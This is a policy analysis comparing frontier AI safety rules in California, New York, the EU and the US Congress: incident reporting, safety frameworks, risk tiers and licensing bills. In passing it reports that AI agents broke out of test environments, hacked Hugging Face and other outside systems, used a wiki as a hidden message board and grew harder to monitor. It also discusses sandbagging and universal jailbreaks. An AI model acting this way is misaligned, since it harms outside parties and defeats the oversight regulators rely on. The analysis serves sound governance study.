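Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the hack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the company, accusing it of making deceptive claims about safety and developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). The suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal doctrine much older than SB 53 that covers conduct harming the community at large. A court can order a defendant to end a nuisance, which goes further than the fines in SB 53.

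### Whether companies now promise less

A law that penalizes companies for breaking their safety plans gives them a reason to promise less. A company that commits to ten named tests breaks its plan if it skips any of them, while a promise to assess risks "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break.

KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain limits. The finding doesn't show that SB 53 caused these changes. A pause could cost a leading developer far more than $1 million, so competition alone could explain them.

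In OpenAI's case, the law may instead have led the company to promise more on paper. The plan it wrote for regulators covers loss of control, which its older policy apparently does not. The trouble began when OpenAI did not publish what it had promised.

More subtly, a company can promise less by keeping two documents. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has a similar pair. If only the compliance document is binding, a company can put its more ambitious commitments in the other and drop them without risking a fine for breaking its framework. A court might not accept this, because the statute defines a framework broadly enough to cover both documents. The ban on misleading statements also applies wherever a company makes them.

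Legislators could remove much of the incentive by setting a minimum for every plan, such as requiring companies to assess each release for a few named dangers and publish the results. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But this minimum would not go out of date when the tests did.

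### The compelled-speech objection

SB 53 requires companies to publish information, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Since *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising, courts have readily accepted duties to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product or service. They are much stricter when a law compels a company to express an opinion, and a risk assessment contains both fact and opinion.

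Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California show which disclosure rules are vulnerable in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of children seeing harmful material, because California had enlisted companies to judge lawful speech. But the judges added that a duty to measure and report other risks from a company's services might be acceptable.

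On that reasoning SB 53 looks fairly safe, since a company can discuss the risk of a model helping with a nerve agent or an autonomous cyberattack without voicing a controversial opinion. A challenger could reply that experts disagree about whether AI could escape human control, so a company that has to discuss that risk is taking a side. California's best answer is that SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and describe them in its own words. That freedom also makes the law weak as a safety rule, but prescribing the content of the plans in more detail would strengthen the First Amendment case against it. A direct requirement to install safeguards would be less open to this objection because it regulates what a company does, although developers might then argue that a model's answers are protected speech.

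## New York's RAISE Act: how a ban on unreasonable risk became a reporting law

In June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by state Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores. The bill would have banned dangerous releases, much like the vetoed SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten law, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, contains no such ban. It takes most of its text from SB 53, but requires faster incident reports and adds a state office that can demand more information.

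### What the ban would have required

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text both houses passed on 12 June, forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. It had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a crime with no meaningful human intervention. The ban also applied to a developer's own use of a model, except for training, testing and legal compliance.

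Before deploying a model, the developer had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, put "appropriate safeguards" in place, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer did not need anyone's permission or have to send its results to the state. If officials thought a release was too dangerous, they had to sue and persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable. The bill did not define "unreasonable," but courts in negligence cases usually decide whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing it against the burden of reducing it.

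The developer of the model with inconclusive virology results could therefore have released it, leaving the Attorney General to prove that the risk was unreasonable. If the law had required a license, the developer could not have released the model while the results remained inconclusive.

The ban would have mattered more if the evidence had been clearly bad. Suppose the developer had run the study of novices, and most of them had made the pathogen with the model's help. Under a pure disclosure rule, the developer could have published that result and released the model anyway, as long as its own safety plan allowed the release. Under the June bill, the release would have been illegal unless safeguards reduced the risk enough, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop it.

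The Attorney General could also have sought fines before anyone was hurt, whereas SB 1047 reserved them for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. But the New York bill did not require developers to undergo audits or tell the state about a release, so officials might have learned of a bad test result only after the model was in use.

The libertarian Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the Attorney General extraordinary discretion to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. The objection has some force because, although a judge would have had the final say, a company facing a large fine and a delayed launch might have given in without a trial.

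### The two texts compared

New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will soon change it through a "chapter amendment". Hochul signed the June text on 19 December 2025 and the amendment that replaced it, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after signing, so the ban seems to have been in force, on paper, for about a week in March.

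| | Bill of June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous releases | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Safeguards | Developer must have "appropriate safeguards" | Developer must publish a plan for safeguards and follow it |
| Large developers | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year |
| Size of disaster | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
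| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | Attorney General may seek them | Not mentioned |
| New state office | None | Yes, in the Department of Financial Services |

The closest provision to the ban in the final law requires a company to explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. As in California, the law doesn't require a company to promise to hold back dangerous models, and although such a promise is enforceable if made, the company can later withdraw it.

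Another New York law lets the Attorney General seek court orders against businesses that persistently break the law. That power is of little use against a dangerous release, because the final RAISE Act no longer makes such a release illegal.

The change from spending to revenue also means that some developers no longer count as large. A start-up that has raised $3 billion, spent $200 million on training and sold nothing would have been large under the June bill but is not under the final law. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) points out that Chinese developers, which generally have lower revenues, may also fall below the threshold. As in California, smaller developers still have some duties, but the law's fines apply only to large ones.

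Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline but narrowed the list of incidents that developers must report. Under the June bill, a developer would have had to report the theft or escape of a model, a critical failure of its controls, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The final law uses California's definitions, most of which require actual harm, so the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably not meet New York's threshold either. It would have been much more likely to qualify under the June bill, because the company's controls failed and the agents broke into another company's systems.

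### Where New York goes further than California

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay its report until it is certain. New York also requires safety plans to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires them to describe how the company "approaches" each one. New York's wording should make a vague plan easier to challenge.

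The new office may be the more important addition. It belongs to the department that regulates banks and insurers in New York, and large developers pay its costs. It can pass companies' summaries of internal risk to other government bodies, which SB 53 does not expressly allow. It can also write regulations that require further reports or publications, so it could probably require companies, without new legislation, to report thefts and losses of control that injured nobody. It probably could not restore the ban, because the law does not limit how much risk a developer may take.

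Another addition bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the office's costs. This resembles a license, but the law gives the office no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, contacts and main owners. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

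Unlike California's SB 53, which protects certain employees who report dangers, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, so employees have to rely on New York's general whistleblower law.

The sponsors presented the result as a victory. Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said the negotiations had proved that SB 53 was not "the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes had a good case on reporting. But legislators at first could not accept Hochul's proposal because it weakened the bill so much, and the final deal still dropped the ban, which would have made a reckless release illegal even if the company's plan allowed it.

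### Why the ban disappeared

In her memorandum on signing the bill, Hochul objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The criticism fits phrases such as "unreasonable risk" and "appropriate safeguards". But the final law specifies only what a company's plan has to discuss and lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, so the standard is no more specific than before.

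Hochul also wanted to match California. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, quotes her describing the law as part of a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment as a step towards reducing the patchwork of state rules. Common definitions let a company write one plan for both states, but they do not explain why the ban had to be removed, because a company could have obeyed both the ban and SB 53.

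Industry pressure is a more likely explanation. The sponsors said in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. Andrews also attributes the changes partly to industry pressure. City & State reports that Hochul opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, which California had already changed substantially at the urging of AI developers. The companies' success in California so gave Hochul a weaker law to copy. None of these accounts links a particular company to the removal of the ban.

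### Federal pressure on state laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, two days after the legislature had sent Hochul the bill and eight days before Hochul signed it. The order, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that 50 different sets of state rules would hold back American companies in a race with the country's adversaries. It uses several kinds of pressure:

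- The Justice Department must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list lose access to some federal broadband money, and other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
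- White House advisers must draft a law for Congress that would do the same more broadly.

StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) says the order bans states from enforcing their AI laws, but the order's text contains no such ban, and a president cannot repeal a state law. A court would have to strike the law down, or Congress or an agency with authority from Congress would have to override it. One ground the order suggests is that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mainly affected farms in other states.

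The order cites a patchwork of state laws as a problem, which may have made a law close to California's more attractive to Hochul. But turning the RAISE Act into a reporting law did not protect it from the order, which specifically directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The June ban, as a limit on conduct, would have been less exposed to that objection.

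*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the administration followed up in July 2026 with a proposal that singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado had already repealed. A greater threat to New York's law would come from Congress, where a draft House bill would stop states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

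### From signing to enforcement

New York has meanwhile continued to prepare. In September 2026 Hochul announced the new office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened registration in November, and large developers must register by 1 January. Attorney General Letitia James created a unit that month to lead enforcement of the law. The office's first public report, with anonymised information about incidents, is due in 2028.

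Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that New York share confidential safety reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. Sharing could matter more as more states pass such laws. Illinois has one that starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

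Hochul has also moved some way back towards direct limits on developers. After several companies' agents broke out of test environments and hacked outside systems, she said in September that the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down. The office can add requirements only for reports and publications, so the legislature would probably have to pass a new law to make developers build one.

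## The EU Code of Practice: a risk decision filed with the regulator

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the risks those models pose, whereas California and New York mainly require developers to publish a plan and follow it. The Act gives little detail about how much developers must reduce the risks, so the European Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 that sets out a procedure for meeting the duty. A developer that signs the Code must decide before release whether a model's risks are acceptable, hold the model back if they are not, and explain the decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. But the developer sets its own limits on risk and does not need the office's approval.

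### What the Act requires

The duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, such a risk comes from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread through the products that other companies build on the model. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a systemic risk.

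The developer must test the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user would. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model with adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

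The Act does not say how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. The Code offers one way to comply, and the European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. A developer that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way. The Code's transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter covers only those with systemic risk.

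### The steps to a decision

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, which takes a developer through six steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** Every developer must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large cyberattacks; loss of human control; and manipulation of people on a large scale. It must also look for others and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
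2. **Analyse them.** The developer tests the model, studies outside evidence, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate".
3. **Compare them with risk tiers.** The developer defines measurable tiers for each risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities.
4. **Add a safety margin.** The margin has to allow for tests that understate the model's abilities, improvements after testing, and safeguards that people find ways around.
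5. **Decide.** The developer may proceed only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add protections and repeat the assessment.
6. **Report.** The developer sends the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the decision.

The Code's rules on testing address some weaknesses of the inability argument. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as likely attackers could, and use methods that reduce the chance of sandbagging. They must also have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. Independent external testers must test the model too, unless the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified. The developer must then count the missing tests as a further source of uncertainty.

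A developer can skip much of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from small, harmless gains, and there must be no other reason to think it riskier. This shortcut, like one in the first draft of SB 1047, is of little use to the company building the most capable model.

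### A model with inconclusive results

The developer of the model with inconclusive virology results would first need a tier for biological weapons. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary company, a model reaches such a tier if its expert-level guidance makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people.

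Nobody can measure that directly, so METR presumes that a new model has reached the tier if its scores on biology tests are similar to those of Claude Opus 4 and two other models, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study of novices, indicates otherwise. The developers of those three models had already decided, as a precaution, to treat them as possibly having reached an equivalent threshold.

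Under this framework, if the model's scores are high enough, the developer must install the safeguards for that tier, even if it has not settled whether the model is dangerous. These safeguards include identity checks for people who want advanced help with biology, monitoring for misuse, filters on the model's answers, and stronger security against theft. The developer must also verify that thousands of hours of attempted attacks do not turn up a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests. Because the model has reached the only tier for biology, the developer must also define a higher one.

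Suppose testers find a universal jailbreak after 300 hours. The developer has to fix the weakness and reassess the risk before it can release the model. If testers then find nothing in a second round of several thousand hours, the developer may conclude that the risk is acceptable and release the model.

The Model Report must then explain why the risk is acceptable, what safety margin the developer used, and what would make the justification fail, such as a new jailbreak. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office must have the report by the day of release, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can first send a shorter report containing the justification, then send the rest up to 15 business days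 later. The public could therefore be using the model for three weeks before officials see the full results.

A less careful company might write a tier that applies only when tests confirm the danger, as SB 53 allows. The Code makes this harder, because the company must justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable and must leave a margin for weak tests. A tier that requires confirmed danger seems to leave no margin. But the Code requires only a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk", so the company could choose a small one and argue that its model falls just short of the tier.

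### Who has to prove what

The Code resembles proof of safety up to release. The developer must produce evidence and may not proceed if it can't justify the risk as acceptable. After that, the Code works more like a disclosure regime, because the developer judges its own evidence and the release goes ahead unless the Commission intervenes.

Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". That seems to require more than reasonable doubt about the model's safety but less than showing that a catastrophe is likely. Inconclusive virology results might be enough if the safeguards were weak or untested, but probably not if the safeguards had held up well under attack.

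Officials would also start late. A developer must finalise its safety framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office access within five business days, so the office should see the tiers about a week before the model is released, but it may not see the results until release day.

The Code's ban on proceeding with an unacceptable risk also covers development and internal use of a model, but the Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. A model used only internally, like Anthropic's Model 2, would therefore seem not to need its own report.

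### Who signed

About two dozen companies had signed the Code when the European Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, but no major Chinese developer. In 2026 the Commission said that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and were following it.

Google signed with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the Act and the Code could slow down AI in Europe, particularly if they departed from EU copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets.

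Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers catastrophic risk. It said other parts of the Code would harm innovation and called the copyright rules an overreach.

### What the AI Office can do

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes its powers. The Commission can demand documents and information, and require access to a model so that its own staff or outside experts can test it. It can also order a developer to comply or to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

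The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion, while California can seek at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

The Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Even then, a developer can offer commitments during a formal dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding instead of issuing an order.

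The EU has since postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but the delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The postponement was part of the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

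### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties. According to Cornelißen, more than 30 companies received requests, and most of them were not already in informal contact with the office. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

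By then it was dealing with the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. California officials had said the hack did not meet their state's threshold for a report, but OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Code requires much more than California's SB 53. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. The report must cover the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, and an analysis of the causes must follow.

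A second incident shows the limits of relying on companies to report. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report but would not say when. Cornelißen notes press reports that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. Without the date of the report, outsiders can't tell whether the company reported on time.

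On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". The EU's cybersecurity agency was already testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the office had since sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the office considered insufficient.

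According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission soon asked the two companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal probes could open in December.

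The companies may have a defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the agents broke into outside systems during tests. Some lawyers therefore think the Act does not cover the incidents, according to Constantin. The Code says signatories should manage risk during development too, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act. The exemption would help a company less if it was testing a model it already sold. If the lawyers are right, the office can still ask whether the models on sale are safe, but it may have no power over some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

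### Self-set limits and private reports

The most serious criticism is that companies write the standards by which the office judges them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the office has little power over definitions of safety and cannot easily compare them. She adds that companies don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups also object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies say about themselves. The groups therefore want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about test results and computing power.

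Companies that signed the Code must explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed, and keep a record of their key decisions for the AI Office to inspect. Martino Lena's point about disclosure is therefore too strong for these companies, but she is right that the office has no common scale for comparing these companies' decisions. The Commission could set one, but it would have to choose the levels while estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

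The Code gives the office a way to raise standards without setting a number. Each framework must be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. The office sees every signatory's framework, so it can ask the company with the loosest tiers why its tiers don't match the strictest company's. Making these comparisons requires enough skilled staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

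The public sees much less than the office does. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. A watchdog such as the Midas Project could not compare OpenAI's promises with its releases if the records of both were confidential. But confidentiality lets a company give officials details that would help attackers or competitors if published. SB 53 covers many of the same companies and requires them to publish their plans, so the two laws partly fill each other's gaps.

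Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty has some basis. The Safety and Security chapter repeatedly asks for "appropriate" measures, and the European Commission took more than a year after publishing it to release a report on how to interpret just one of its ten commitments. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains who inside a company should be responsible for risk. But the Act on its own is even vaguer, so a developer that refuses the Code still faces legal uncertainty.

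The burden depends on how many companies the rules cover. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15, but they warned hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or give developers a quick way to show that a model is not at the frontier. Smaller companies can already send less detailed reports. The Code itself does not make developers wait for an official's decision, though critics blame EU rules for late launches of AI products in Europe.

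## Bills in Congress to license models or block their release

Developers covered by the laws of California, New York and the EU decide for themselves whether to release a model, though the European Commission can later restrict or recall it. Since 2023, members of Congress have proposed several ways to give a federal body that decision, or at least an early look at the model. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

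Three of these proposals date from before 2026. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for a licensing system, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). In December 2024, Mitt Romney and a bipartisan group of four other senators introduced S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

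| | Framework of 2023 | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models such as GPT-4; high-risk uses such as facial recognition | More than 10^26 operations, if the model is available in the US and is general-purpose or built for a dangerous field | More than 10^26 operations |
| Evidence | The company's programs for testing and managing risk | Results of a test that officials design and the developer runs | Government tests, using files the developer hands over |
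| Deadline | None | 90 days for each review | None for tests; 360 days for a plan for permanent rules |
| Burden of proof | On the company, to get a license | Developer supplies evidence; officials must find the risk too great | Nobody has to prove anything about the model |
| Penalty | Not stated | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model | At least $1 million a day |

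### A license for the company

Under the 2023 framework, a company building a model like GPT-4 would have needed a license from an independent oversight body. To qualify, it would have needed programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The body could have audited applicants, and victims could have sued companies for harm. Senator Blumenthal called the framework a blueprint for legislation at a 2023 hearing, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*.

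WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) said the plan would allow only licensed companies to work on such models. That is stricter than a rule about release, because an unlicensed company could not build the model. But the license conditions concern the company's procedures more than the danger of any one model. A company with a good testing program might have kept its license while releasing the model with inconclusive virology results, because the framework did not set an unacceptable level of risk and would have left the oversight body to do so later.

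### How officials would have refused a model

S. 5616 is the most detailed plan of the three for deciding on individual models. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, under an official whom the Senate had to confirm. A review would have worked as follows:

1. **The office designs a test.** It has a year to do this, working with other agencies such as the Energy Department. The test has to show whether a model increases the risk of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats above a baseline.
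2. **The developer runs the test.** It sends the office the results and written notice that it wants to release the model.
3. **The office may open a review.** It can demand more material, and has 90 days to judge whether the developer's safeguards are sufficient, using a standard scoring guide.
4. **The office may prohibit the release.** It has to find that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, tell the developer within five days of finishing the review, and explain why.
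5. **The developer may try again.** It can submit new material for another 90-day review, or ask the commerce secretary to overturn the decision, which also takes up to 90 days.

The bill's review process resembles drug approval under the weak law of 1938 more than under the 1962 law. The office does not have to review every model, and a developer can go ahead without a favorable decision. The bill also doesn't say that the developer has to wait during a review, although the commerce secretary could have fixed that by setting timelines in regulations.

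Once a review began, the office would have had the advantage over the developer. For the model with inconclusive virology results, it could have asked for the missing study of novices and treated its absence as a sign that the developer had not done enough to reduce the risk. The developer could probably have challenged a final refusal in court under general administrative law, but judges often defer to agencies on technical questions. In practice, the burden of proof would have depended on how willing officials were to refuse a model because they doubted its safety.

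A refusal followed by a successful second review could take about six months. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months, so a developer might have a newer model to submit by the time it won approval.

The baseline is the hardest part of the bill to put into practice. S. 5616 defines it as a person's ability to create one of these threats without a frontier model that the bill covers. Suppose researchers compare novices who have the model with novices who don't, and the success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs roughly

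*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. If the model raises the success rate from 2% to 20% (invented figures), about 44 people in each group are enough. If it raises the rate from 2% to 3%, the study needs about 3,800 in each group. So a modest study would expose a very dangerous model, while a smaller increase, which could still matter if many people tried to build weapons, would go undetected.

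A novice without a covered model could still use a model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations. As those smaller models improve, the baseline rises, and a new frontier model adds less to it. The office could therefore have found a small added risk even though the total danger had grown.

S. 5616 covered only the five threats it listed, so the office could not have required tests for loss of control except where it overlapped with one of them. The review would have applied only when a developer wanted to give outsiders access, so a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company used only internally, would not have needed one.

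### Compulsory tests without a pass mark

S. 2938 covers loss of control but drops the power to refuse permission. It would require developers to join an Energy Department testing program and to hand over a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that make up the model) on request. Nobody could release a covered model without complying.

The department would give each developer a report on the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them. The bill requires developers to supply evidence, but not to follow the recommendations or show that their models are safe, so a developer could release a model that had done very badly on the tests.

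Its main purpose is to inform Congress. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to propose permanent rules based on the results, including possible licensing and certification. The secretary would also have to develop options, including nationalization, for responding if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill defines this as AI that at least matches people at most tasks and might change itself in ways that escape human control. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

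Testing by the Energy Department would produce better evidence than the summaries of internal risk that companies write under SB 53. The department's testers could examine the model themselves and would have to attack it at least as skilfully as real attackers were likely to. However, the bill doesn't define what counts as taking part in the testing. If a developer has to wait for the tests to finish, a slow department could delay a release indefinitely. If the developer only has to enroll and hand over files, the public could be using the model before the department had tested it.

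The definition of loss of control is also too broad. It includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which covers a chatbot that writes a long answer when a user asked for a short one. Testers would have to separate such failures from dangerous ones for their figures to be useful to Congress.

### A duty of care and a power to block

Pressure for a stronger law grew in September 2026. Over the summer, several companies' AI agents had broken into outside systems. Then Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, partly because, he said, AI developers sincerely think the technology might wipe out humanity this decade. Leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, and AI-related stocks fell worldwide on 14 September.

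Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were already negotiating a bill. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that they were discussing a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, the government could also block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge a block in federal court.

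Three days later, Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, and to send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable".

The plan combined SB 1047's standard of reasonable care with a way for officials to check a company's precautions before a release. But a secretary who didn't want to regulate AI could have chosen not to ask for proof, and Reuters's description of the plan included no provision for delaying a release if the government said nothing.

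The negotiators had also not settled whether the developer or the government would have to go to court. Someone who wants a quick court order generally has to persuade the judge that they are likely to win the case. If the secretary could block a model by order, the developer would have to sue and meet that test, and the model would stay off the market in the meantime. If the government had to ask a judge to block the model, the government would have to meet the test, and the developer could release the model unless the judge acted first. With evidence as unclear as the virology results, either side might fail to persuade a judge, so whether the model could be released would probably depend on which side had to go to court.

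On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders demanding that the government set binding safety standards, with no role for companies in writing their own. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The signers also wanted mandatory independent evaluations before a company used a model internally or released it, and wanted states to keep the right to pass stricter laws. They included Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The signers did not specify who should bear the burden of proof, and a binding standard could place it on either side.

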